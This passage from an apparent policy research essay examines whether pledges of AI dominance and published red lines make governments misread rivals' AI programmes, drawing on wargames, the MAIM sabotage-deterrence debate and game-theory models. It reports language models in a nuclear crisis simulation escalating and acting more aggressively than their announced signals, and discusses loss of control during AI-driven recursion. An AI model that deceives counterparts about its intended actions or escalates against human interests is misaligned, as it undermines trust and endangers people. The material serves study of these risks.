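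In Girven's shorter account, China announces the programme, whereas in Predd and colleagues' account, American intelligence reports it. The difference would matter in a real crisis, because an announcement is easy to make and might be meant to impress investors or frighten Washington. A secret decision is more worrying, unless the rival planted the report.

Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they looked for ways to give American laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. These measures would speed up American AI without interfering with Chinese laboratories. Other, riskier options might help America in the race but make a crisis with China more dangerous. How seriously players considered these options depended on what they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain.

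Players who believe in first-mover advantage need less certainty to act, because they expect missing a real threat to do more harm. Two players could therefore agree that the Chinese programme had a 20 per cent chance of success and still disagree about whether to sabotage it. Israel's size and position probably lowered its threshold for acting against the Syrian reactor in the same way.

Players' recommendations also depended on how much time they thought they had. Suppose, as before, that a false alarm causes a loss of 30 and a missed threat a loss of 70. If the probability of a real threat is 0.40, acting at once has an expected loss of 0.60 × 30, or 18. Officials could instead spend a month finding out for certain, and act only if the threat was real. If there is an 80 per cent chance that they would still be in time to act, the expected loss from checking first is 0.40 × 0.20 × 70, or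 5.6. If the chance is only 20 per cent, the expected loss rises to 22.4 and they should act at once. The two options have the same expected loss when the chance of still being in time is about 36 per cent.

Players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a response so aggressive that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures, some of which exist to catch false alarms. Players also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a rival's AGI would give the rival a durable advantage. This seems better than bypassing procedures, because a check that takes a week is useful in many situations where a month would be too long.

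Players who worried more about the safety of AGI than about falling behind China were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Both camps saw the same intelligence, but RAND didn't assign their beliefs. A player who already favoured confronting China might have adopted the idea of a first-mover advantage to justify that position, so the exercises can't establish that the belief caused the advice.

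Promising dominance might lead officials to believe that second place would be very damaging. An official who has spent years saying that America must lead will probably believe this even if no voter would punish him for waiting. He would then act on weaker evidence of a rival's capability because he thinks the country has more to lose, not because he fears a penalty for breaking a promise. Most discussions of audience costs leave out this possibility, and an experiment would have to measure it separately from the fear of a penalty.

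### When nobody knows who attacked

Two of RAND's other scenarios involve doubt about who carried out an attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which players had to advise on a cyberattack before anyone had established who was behind it. Players treated identifying the attacker as one of the main things the government needed to do before it could respond.

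RAND then ran seven games between June 2025 and April 2026 in which China exploited Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs. The Chinese campaign began with disinformation and ended with physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that players struggled to attribute the attacks and choose a response in time, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical sabotage were hard to tell apart. Two-hour games probably exaggerate the difficulty, since real officials would have days or weeks and help from intelligence agencies, although a real culprit would also work harder to hide.

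The same difficulty would affect MAIM. If America responded to unclear signs of China's AI capability by secretly sabotaging a Chinese computing site, Chinese officials would have to decide whether they were looking at an attack, an accident or the work of a third country. Even if China had pledged to retaliate against any attack on its AI infrastructure, it might not know whether the pledge applied.

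### Games about attacking a rival's AI

RAND's game Breakwater is much closer to the question of preventive action. Players manage a race between the United States and China in which either side might use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other down. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) lists what the game's designers want to learn, including when competitors would resort to such attacks and how their beliefs about the timing of AI progress affect the risks they accept. RAND has so far offered only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so Breakwater is more useful for identifying questions than as evidence of how states would act.

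Intelligence Rising is an older game about the same kind of race. Typically, four teams play governments, such as China and the United States, and technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that see themselves as falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI". The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. They have also found that chip supply disruptions slow AI progress without stopping it, and make the situation less stable.

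"Sometimes" could mean one game in five or one in fifty. Players may also attack more readily than real leaders would, because a simulated war is exciting and kills nobody. The finding still suggests one way a position pledge could be dangerous. A government that promised "unchallenged" dominance will see itself as falling behind sooner than one that promised to be among the leaders, and in these games the governments that felt behind were the ones that attacked. Nobody has tested whether such a promise makes players feel behind.

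On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a crisis exercise with a bipartisan group of members from the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The members made Washington's decisions and an AI agent made Beijing's in a crisis that began in the summer of 2027. CSIS's *Red Kraken* is named after the agent, which its makers trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

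These players were unusually relevant because members of Congress are part of the audience that might punish a president for breaking a pledge. But a single session can't show whether another group would have chosen differently. The opponent's behavior is also hard to interpret. The agent was trained on documented operations, which are only the ones somebody discovered, so it could understate how well China hides. Past hacks also don't show how Beijing would react to an American red line on AI, because it has never faced one.

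### Wargames that compare groups

An exercise with a few expert groups can reveal options that officials had not considered and gaps in their information. It is harder to find out what caused a group's choice. If one group attacks and another waits, the reason could be the scenario, the people or whoever spoke first. Researchers can better identify the cause by running the same game with many groups and changing one feature for some of them, chosen at random.

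In War on the Rocks, one team described how it uses wargames as experiments, collecting enough plays to analyse the results statistically. Its Signal game provided data on how low-yield nuclear weapons affect escalation. A later game, Tantalus, combines cyber, nuclear and conventional operations to compare how well deterrence works in cyberspace. In both games, the researchers were mainly interested in how different weapons affect a conflict, not in what governments had said about them beforehand.

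The best model for the AI problem is probably a 580-player crisis wargame that Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer published in 2023. All groups faced the same crisis between nuclear powers, but some had a cyber weapon that could disrupt the rival's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system was vulnerable. The researchers compared the groups' choices to study whether uncertainty about new technology pushes governments to strike first or makes them hold back.

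A researcher could make the same comparison with pledges by telling half the groups that their president promised last year to stop the rival's AI programme, instead of telling half that they have a cyber weapon. Telling them would be easy, but it would be harder to make players feel that the promise is theirs. The cyber weapon doesn't raise this problem because players can use it without feeling anything about owning it.

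Schneider also helped run a crisis game in which the players had their own AI system. *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, an archive record by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, says that people from government, the armed forces, industry and universities had to decide how to use a new AI tool as tension rose between China and the United States over Taiwan. A government in that position must estimate both its rival's intentions and its own system's reliability, and both estimates are uncertain. If its warning of the rival's breakthrough came from the tool, doubt about the tool's reliability adds to doubt about the rival's intentions.

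### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Simulations with language models as players are far cheaper to run than exercises with officials. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely inspired by the Cold War. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

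Both sides moved at the same time. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of what it would do and an action, which didn't have to match the signal. The models picked from 30 options, described only in words, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Payne concludes that threats more often provoked counter-escalation than compliance. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, and the figure fell to 18 per cent once a player had used a tactical nuclear weapon. The few threats that succeeded came from players that had already shown they would follow through. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

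The 25 per cent figure covers everything from alerts and posturing upwards, so many of these actions were much milder than the word "nuclear" suggests. Opponents that stayed at the same level also count as not having de-escalated, although a deterrent threat may only be meant to stop them from escalating further. The figure would be more informative alongside the rate of de-escalation after conventional moves.

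Payne also reports that high mutual credibility sped up conflict, which would be evidence against the idea that believable pledges keep the peace. The comparison of credible with less credible pairs is based on the three games in which a model played itself.

| Players | Credibility of each side | First nuclear use | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 against itself | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
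| GPT-5.2 against itself | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash against itself | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The pair with low credibility used nuclear weapons first, and one of the two pairs with high credibility played for the full 40 turns. Only the Claude game in the table fits Payne's claim. At most, the table shows that credible players can escalate quickly. Three games with three different models can't show that credibility was the reason.

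The models' public signals resemble very short pledges, since each told the opponent what the player was about to do. Overall, actions matched signals about 70 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its signals in 84 per cent of its low-level moves, but in the middle of the escalation ladder, which includes the first use of tactical nuclear weapons, 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Its signals evidently did little to restrain it. But each signal lasted one turn, and with no voters or allies to punish a broken one, only the opponent's opinion was at stake. The results are therefore poor evidence about promises that a government makes to its own public and has to defend for years.

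The study is more useful on how a player's record affects the way others interpret its actions. In one game, Gemini's written assessment raised the possibility that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" was hiding preparations for a real nuclear strike, but Gemini forecast only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, which an accident in the simulation turned into full-scale nuclear war. Payne treats this as a case of recognising a danger and failing to act on it, but Gemini's forecast was closer to GPT-5.2's choice than the outcome suggests.

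Payne built accidents into the game. With a small probability, the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that model, so the opponent saw what looked like a deliberate attack. This is a good way to create an ambiguous signal, and because the accidents are random, it could show how often players mistake an accident for an attack. About 18 of the 21 games had at least one accident. A larger set of games could test whether a player is more likely to retaliate for an accident after publicly promising to answer any escalation.

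Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's play greatly. Against the other two models, it won none of its 4 open-ended games and 6 of its 8 games with a deadline. If the deadline made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The change in its conduct is stronger evidence than the change in its results, because it rarely used tactical nuclear weapons in open-ended games but used them in every game with a deadline. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects. Some of RAND's human players also wanted drastic action when they thought time was short, and the Chinese programme in their scenario had its own 12-month deadline.

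The instructions may have produced some of the escalation. In some scenarios, the models read that they could lose their allies by backing down, and in one, a rising power read that its opportunity might not come again. A model that refuses to make concessions after reading this may only be following its assigned role. Payne suggests that the concessions are missing either because training teaches models to escalate but not to give in, or because the models treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation. Another article in War on the Rocks, from September 2026, argued that the sources of such escalation are unknown. If so, nobody can say whether the same causes would affect human leaders in the same position.

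Some evidence suggests that language models would not respond to a crisis as officials would. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected the models' responses. This makes them doubtful stand-ins for officials, but it is also a good reason to test any model that officials might consult about a rival's AI.

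### The experiment that is missing

These tests changed many things between one group or game and the next.

| Test | Who made the decisions | What differed between groups or games |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | Six groups with experience of policy or AI | The players and their beliefs |
| Intelligence Rising | Teams playing governments and companies | The players and their moves |
| Congressional exercise, July 2026 | House members, against an AI agent | Nothing, since it was one session |
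| Cyber and nuclear wargame, 2023 | Groups drawn from 580 players | Cyber weapons and vulnerabilities |
| Nuclear crisis simulation, 2026 | Three language models | Opponents, scenarios and deadlines |

None of these exercises and simulations compared players who had inherited or made a pledge with similar players who hadn't. The survey experiments described earlier come closer in some respects, but each covers only part of the experiment that is still needed. Levy and colleagues randomly varied what a president had promised, but their respondents judged the president's choice rather than making it themselves. Tetlock and colleagues randomly varied which participants first took a position, but then gave them no new evidence. Friedman and colleagues had officials weigh uncertain intelligence, but none of those officials had promised anything.

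The participants should be current or recent officials, each leading an invented country. The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of four groups: no pledge, a promise to stay ahead in AI, a threat to sabotage the rival if it built a certain system, or a promise never to attack the rival's AI projects. The countries should be invented because Americans playing the United States would have their president's real promises in mind, even in the group with no pledge.

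Having participants read about a pledge is probably not enough to test whether it constrains them. Some participants would record a short speech making the pledge, and would expect former legislators to question them afterwards about what they did. The others would record a speech on another subject and expect the same questioning. Otherwise, the strain of speaking in public or having to explain themselves could cause a difference between the groups that had nothing to do with the pledge.

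All participants would estimate the probability that the rival's programme was dangerous at three points: before learning about the pledge, after the speech, and after reading an intelligence report. Suppose they are told in the briefing that 10 in 100 comparable programmes proved dangerous, then read in the report that the rival's researchers have stopped publishing, which happens in 80 per cent of dangerous programmes and 40 per cent of harmless ones. The correct estimate rises from 0.10 to 0.18. If participants who had threatened sabotage also started at 0.10 but moved to 0.31, they would be treating the evidence as twice as strong as it was, which would be a reading effect.

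Real reports don't come with such percentages, so half the participants should get a version without them. That version would have no correct answer, but the researchers could still compare how far the four groups changed their estimates. The researchers should tell all participants that the evidence dates from before the pledge became public. Otherwise, participants could reasonably suspect that the rival had stopped publishing because of the pledge. Some participants should also skip the early estimates, in case writing one down makes people reluctant to change it.

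A pledge's binding effect is hard to measure if pledges also change officials' estimates. Among officials who end up at 0.31, those with a pledge will then differ from those without one. An official who reaches 0.31 without a pledge may be unusually suspicious by nature, while one who reaches it with a pledge may be an ordinary official whom the pledge has alarmed. Comparing how often the two groups choose sabotage would therefore mix the effect of temperament with the effect of the pledge.

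The researchers would avoid this problem by using a second set of participants. They would give these participants an estimate attributed to the country's analysts, chosen at random between 0.05 and 0.60, instead of asking for their own, and check that they accepted it. The proportion choosing sabotage at each value would show roughly where each group's threshold lies. If participants without a pledge began to favour sabotage at about 0.30 and those who had threatened it began at about 0.15, the pledge would have halved the threshold without changing anyone's estimate.

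The researchers should then ask these participants how much harm they would expect from a missed threat and from a false alarm. A promise to stay ahead might lower the threshold for responding by persuading people that falling behind would be disastrous. Someone who thinks falling behind is tolerable could make the same choice because they fear the legislators' questions. Advice to keep pledges vague might help the person who fears those questions, but it would do little for someone who believes falling behind would be disastrous.

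Exercises could also usefully vary what the public will eventually learn. Half the participants could hear that inspectors will establish the truth within a year, and the other half that nobody outside the rival's government ever will. In the earlier example, a penalty for waiting lowered the threshold much less if it applied only when the threat was real. If the prospect of an inspection makes participants with a pledge more willing to wait, better ways of checking a rival's AI after the fact could reduce the pressure to act on weak evidence.

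Experiments should give participants more choices than sabotage or doing nothing. In Two Moonshots, many players turned first to investment and energy policy, and a government can also ask the rival for an explanation or restrict its access to chips. An experiment that left out these options would make pledges look more dangerous than they are. One that included them might find that a promise to stay ahead leads participants to spend more, while a threat of sabotage leads them to choose sabotage. That would explain why the US government has been able to promise dominance for years and still respond so mildly to Chinese models.

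The experiment would need many more people than most exercises have. If 30 per cent of participants without a pledge choose sabotage, researchers would need about 93 participants in each of the two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 50 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a rise to 40 per cent would take about 356 per group. If teams make the decisions, each team counts once, and all 52 of RAND's runs together would be too few to detect even the rise to 50 per cent. Individual officials are easier to recruit in these numbers. Friedman and colleagues recruited 208 at the National War College, enough to test for a large effect of one kind of pledge.

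Two surveys have asked people about striking a rival's AI, but with only about 40 respondents, they are too small to support firm conclusions. With 40 people split into two groups of 20, a difference of almost 30 percentage points could be due to chance.

Language models could help prepare exercises for officials. Payne has published the code for his simulation, so another researcher could add a public pledge to half the games and run thousands of them to find confusing instructions or options that the models never choose. The results would not replace those from officials, because a thousand games between the same three models show precisely how those models play but can't be treated as decisions by a thousand independent leaders.

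Even in a well-designed experiment, officials would know that no site will be attacked and no election is at stake, so they would probably be less afraid than a president of both breaking a pledge and starting a war. These two effects bias their choices in opposite directions, and it isn't obvious which is larger. Their probability estimates are less affected, because participants can misjudge a report about an invented laboratory in much the same way as a report about a real one.

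## Would published red lines for AI make misreading less likely?

Published red lines would probably help a rival more than the government that draws them. A rival that knows what would provoke an attack can avoid doing it by accident. The government still has to work out, from satellite pictures and intelligence reports, whether the rival has crossed the line. For AI, the line analysts discuss most is AI systems carrying out AI research without people. Foreign governments would struggle to detect this, and leading AI companies are planning to do it for commercial reasons.

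### The case for threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They begin by predicting that no great power would let a rival be the only country with superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, including its own allies. On this view, states will threaten sabotage, and sometimes carry it out, even if nobody publishes a doctrine about it.

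They think the most dangerous moment would come with what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their own successors with very little human involvement. Each generation could speed up work on the next, so a lead of a few months might grow into one that no other country could close. Less human supervision would also make losing control more likely. For both reasons, a recursion is their main example of a red line.

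*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments tell one another roughly what would provoke them and arrange their responses on an escalation ladder, from limited, covert interference to open attack. A rival could then see how worried the others were and stop while the damage was still small. The threat would also give governments leverage to demand inspections, so they could rely less on spying. The proposed deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is therefore a conditional pledge that is also meant to make evidence of a rival's capability clearer.

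### Can anyone see the line?

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis checked the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the paper, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence altogether. Three of the conditions concern the red line: the rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing it, and other governments must be able to monitor it and explain it clearly. The other four are the familiar requirements that the threat be credible and severe enough to sway the rival.

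Abecassis thinks a red line at fully automated AI research is not clear enough or easy enough to monitor. AI gets better at research a little at a time, so a rival could advance in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. A model built to write software also becomes more useful for AI research, and its developers can't predict how good it will be. They can also improve it after training, for instance by giving it better tools. A foreign government would have to track all this from outside.

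Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, make the same point by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is a single event that a government can detect in time to react. If the United States moved gradually towards superintelligence, China would have no comparable moment at which to respond. Like Arnold, they worry that a country could disperse its AI work or hide it.

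Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that some cases would be obvious. They think disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival country were designing the next generation by themselves. Abecassis also worried that a recursion could finish too quickly for anyone to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

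This reply addresses the concern about speed better than the concern about clarity. A recursion that lasted a year would give officials time to investigate, but they would still need to know what to look for. Suppose AI systems do 80 per cent of a laboratory's research in January and 95 per cent in June. A foreign government couldn't tell from the phrase "fully autonomous" whether to act in either month, and the worrying reports would probably arrive well before the obvious case that Hendrycks and Khoja describe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the early stages of AI improving AI are arguably under way already, because coding agents now do so much of the engineering.

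In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM agrees with them that limited visibility and doubt about whether sabotage would work make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. But the commenter doesn't think these are problems yet, because laboratories have terrible security and only a few data centres can train the best models. That seems fair for now, though it means MAIM depends on laboratories staying easy to spy on.

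Abecassis also sees the demand for inspections as circular. A government needs inspections to know whether a rival has crossed the line, but it can only get them by credibly threatening to attack if the rival crosses it. A government could escape this circle by basing its first demand on what its spies report. But that evidence would be partial, so the government would know least at the most dangerous stage of the process.

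### A published line can change who crosses it

Publishing red lines could also make the evidence less ambiguous, which neither side of the debate discusses much. Suppose that 10 in 100 large AI projects are dangerous, and that every dangerous project and half of the harmless ones use more than a certain amount of computing power. Seeing a project pass that level raises the probability that it is dangerous from 0.10 to only about 0.18. Now suppose governments announce the level as a red line, and most harmless developers stay below it to avoid trouble, so only 5 per cent of harmless projects pass it. The same observation now raises the probability to about 0.69.

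Published red lines can make misreading less likely only if harmless developers can stay below them without giving up much. Abecassis would draw the line early, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Other governments could monitor such a line, but ordinary cloud companies have good commercial reasons to cross it. He accepts that drawing the line there would delay some of AI's benefits.

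A red line at recursion would allow much more harmless work, but it may be even worse at separating peaceful developers from hostile ones. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. If peaceful and hostile developers all plan to cross the line, crossing it reveals little about a country's intentions. MAIM's supporters can answer that intentions hardly matter, because anyone could lose control of a recursion. But then the US government would have to stop its own companies from crossing the line, which would be awkward for an administration that has promised unchallenged dominance.

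### A hair-trigger balance

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that the MAIM proposal would make war by mistake more likely. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each country would watch the other with near paranoia because nobody could tell when a rival's AI had reached the critical point.

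Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence. They argue that poor visibility and the chance of a sudden breakthrough would push states towards early or mistaken attacks even if nobody had proposed MAIM. In their view, MAIM makes such attacks less likely by adding communication, limited first steps and inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right about where much of the danger comes from, but that doesn't show that threatening sabotage reduces it. In the earlier example, a government acts when the probability of a real threat passes 0.30. The race itself could lower that threshold by making a missed threat more harmful. A public threat of sabotage could lower it further, to 0.25 or even 0.10, because waiting would then bring a penalty for the government. To justify threatening sabotage, they need to show that it deters enough dangerous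 projects, or improves the evidence enough, to make up for the lower threshold.

Their case also depends heavily on the forecast that states would turn to sabotage anyway. Delaney, who co-wrote the comparison of MAIM with nuclear deterrence, breaks this forecast into three steps in a later review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China expected this, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If it caused such a delay, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these estimates give about a 25 per cent chance that all three steps would happen.

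These figures are one analyst's judgement, but they are useful because they separate claims that people in the debate often treat as one. On these figures, the chance that China both fears American superintelligence and acts on that fear is 0.70 × 0.60, or 42 per cent. If the true chance is that low, a government that announces a sabotage doctrine might create a danger that would not otherwise have arisen. Abecassis also asks why nobody has seen threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, aimed at stopping AI progress. One answer is that governments don't yet believe the stakes are as high as MAIM assumes.

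Two newer arguments bear on the same forecast. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of an AI race: a rival could pull ahead, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the AI. They point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same balance of power and each conclude that it would win a war. They add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quick to use force in a crisis.

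Hendrycks and Khoja could cite most of this to support their claim that the race is the problem, but one of the paper's examples counts against them. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Under MAIM, states would use this kind of covert interference on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, which could make each side's picture of the balance less accurate. Rendall and colleagues also find that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, avoiding a race may still be easier than managing one with threats.

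In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, Mazarr disputes that there will be a moment worth attacking over. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and through many small steps, so a country might lead in one field and trail in another. He says most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He prefers mutual promises not to attack, but admits that leaders' beliefs will matter as much as the facts.

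If Mazarr is right that progress is gradual, red lines are both harder to draw and less necessary. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that a recursion would break the gradual pattern. Nobody has observed a recursion, so the disagreement is unresolved.

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps makes the unusual argument that accelerating the development of AGI could make the strategic balance more stable. If she is right, sabotage that slows a rival could prolong the period in which misreading is most dangerous.

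### Vague lines and warning shots

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly notes that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but he thinks Russia would be bolder if it knew that intrusions would always go unpunished.

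These examples show that a threat can be vague about how much is too much. They are weaker support for a vague line about AI, because a government can easily notice a blackout or detect aircraft on radar. With a secret AI project, officials could be unsure both how much the rival has done and how much is too much. The grid may also have stayed on for reasons unrelated to the generals' hints.

The comparison with law has a similar weakness. Judges apply vague words like "reasonable" all the time, but they hear both parties before deciding. If Washington decided that a Chinese project had become unreasonable, it would be both accuser and judge, and it might not have asked China for an explanation.

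They do accept some limits. They say a rival wouldn't know what to avoid if a threat were triggered by a term as empty as "AGI", and they want governments to clarify vague lines by talking. This is probably their best reply. The United States and China now have a dialogue where they could do this, although Trump and Xi didn't settle on a definition of superintelligence in November. Surveys on North Korea and on China's territorial disputes also suggest that leaders lose little public support when they don't carry out vague threats, so such threats may create less pressure to act on a doubtful report.

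Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talking fails, a limited early attack would show the rival that it had crossed a line. But they also say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. The two claims don't fit together well. A laboratory whose training run fails can learn that it has crossed a Chinese red line only if it knows that the failure was sabotage, that China was responsible and what China objected to. An anonymous attack might make AI development slower and more expensive, but it would be a poor way to communicate a line. An attack that the state claimed responsibility for would communicate the line better and would be harder for the victim to ignore.

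They also expect that if the rival fortifies its AI projects and refuses to negotiate despite a series of limited attacks, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. This seems much too confident, because a country with a harmless programme would also want to protect it from further attacks. Suppose 90 per cent of dangerous programmes and 60 per cent of harmless ones would be fortified after an attack. If other states had put the probability that a rival's programme was dangerous at 10 per cent, seeing it fortified should raise that to only about 14 per cent.

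Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient to avoid strategic disaster, not to win the race. A Chinese official who accepted MAIM's reasoning could mistake an American government following this advice for one preparing a bid for dominance.

*Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, offers some formal support for the idea that mild pressure can produce better information. It models a declining state that doesn't know whether a rising one shares its interests. In the model, limited containment short of war reduces the rising state's incentive to fake cooperation, so its cooperative acts become more believable and can persuade the declining state not to attack. The result supports measures such as export controls more than sabotage.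 It also depends on the declining state paying attention to cooperation, and the research on Iran's 2015 concession suggests that the people who most need reassurance are the least moved by it.

### When hidden arming leads to war

Debs and Monteiro (2014) studied a more general version of the problem in *Known Unknowns*. In their model, one state can invest in weapons that would make it much stronger later. A second state fears this and can attack before the weapons are ready. Whether they fight depends mainly on whether the second state can see the investment.

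If a state can always detect its rival's arming, there is no war, because the rival knows that arming would bring an attack and so doesn't arm. If the rival might get away with arming in secret, it may be tempted to present its new strength as an accomplished fact. The state knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the rival is arming at all.

Arming must also be worth the trouble. Debs and Monteiro say that the effect of militarisation is smaller than its cost when:

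δ[w(1) − w(0)] ≤ k

Here w(1) − w(0) is how much better the first state would do in a war with the weapons than without them. The factor δ discounts that gain because it comes later, and k is the cost of the investment. When the condition holds, the first state has no reason to arm, so its rival has no buildup to prevent.

A simplified game with invented numbers shows how poor visibility can lead a government to attack harmless states. Suppose a rival loses 20 by arming and gains 50 if it succeeds. If it is attacked, it loses 30 and its weapons are destroyed. The government loses 70 from a missed threat and 30 from a false alarm, as before. It always attacks when it detects arming, and it never mistakes a harmless programme for a weapons programme.

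Suppose the government detects 40 per cent of secret programmes and attacks only those. The rival's expected value from arming is then 0.60 × 50 − 0.40 × 30 − 20, or −2, so it doesn't arm. If the government detects 20 per cent, the value rises to 0.80 × 50 − 0.20 × 30 − 20, or 14, and the rival is tempted to arm.

In that situation, no predictable policy is safe for the government. If it attacked only when it had evidence of arming, the rival would always arm. If it always attacked, the rival would have no reason to arm, which would leave the government no reason to attack. In an equilibrium of the game, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the rival arms about 35 per cent of the time. When the government has detected nothing, it still attacks about 41 per cent of the time, and seven in ten of those attacks hit a rival that isn't arming. These percentages give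 an idea of how unsure each side would be about the other, though real governments don't decide on war at random.

If a public pledge adds a penalty of 20 for failing to stop a real threat, the government's action threshold falls from 0.30 to 0.25. A rival that knows this arms 29 per cent of the time instead of 35. The government still attacks 41 per cent of the time when it has detected nothing, because that rate depends on the rival's gains and losses, which the pledge hasn't changed. Because the rival now arms less often, each of those attacks is more likely to be a mistake, and three in four are false alarms.

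Debs and Monteiro report a similar result: the more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't arming. Supporters of MAIM often cite the vulnerability of AI projects as an advantage because it makes the threat believable. In this model, that vulnerability also makes an attack on a state that isn't arming more likely.

The model supports MAIM's proposed inspections much more than its proposed threats. In the example, raising the detection rate from 20 to 40 per cent ends both the secret arming and the attacks without evidence, while the pledge ends neither. Some threat is still needed, because a rival that feared no attack would have no reason to mind being detected.

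AI fits the model imperfectly. A government that detects a data centre still doesn't know whether its rival is arming, so better satellites alone wouldn't provide the transparency that keeps the peace in the model. The model also assumes that the state decides whether to arm. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, an earlier summary of the same research, reports that large and rapid shifts in power caused by economic growth are rare, and that most come from military investment. AI progress is partly economic growth and partly military investment. Chinese or American companies could change the balance of power while pursuing customers, without their government making any decision that a threat could deter.

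### RAND's models of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, examine whether two countries would race at all. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI and receive A, while the other receives B. Their chances are equal if they choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

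Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does when:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the expected gain from accelerating while the rival doesn't. Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.30, so this gain is 12. The table gives one country's expected payoff at two values of the shared cost.

| Shared cost of acceleration | Neither accelerates | Only this country does | Only the rival does | Both do |
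|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70 | 74 | 50 | 62 |
| 20 | 70 | 62 | 38 | 50 |

When the cost is 8, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 62 instead of 70. When the cost is 20, each country prefers to do what it expects its rival to do, whether that is keeping the baseline pace or accelerating. Both outcomes are stable, so the countries' problem is to coordinate on the better one.

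This second case could easily involve misreading, but the model does not include any. Abraham and colleagues assume that the countries have the same information and the same view of the risks, leaving incomplete information and differing perceptions for later work. Each country chooses without knowing the other's choice and has no evidence about it to misread. The model also omits sabotage and earlier pledges.

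Under the payoffs in the table, at a cost of 20, a country should accelerate once it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that its rival is accelerating. Suppose its estimate starts at 30 per cent and it then sees something, such as a rush to buy chips, that is twice as likely if the rival is accelerating as if it is not. Its estimate rises to 46 per cent, so it accelerates too. A leader's promise of dominance could have the same effect on a rival even without any chip purchases, making a race more likely without binding the leader.

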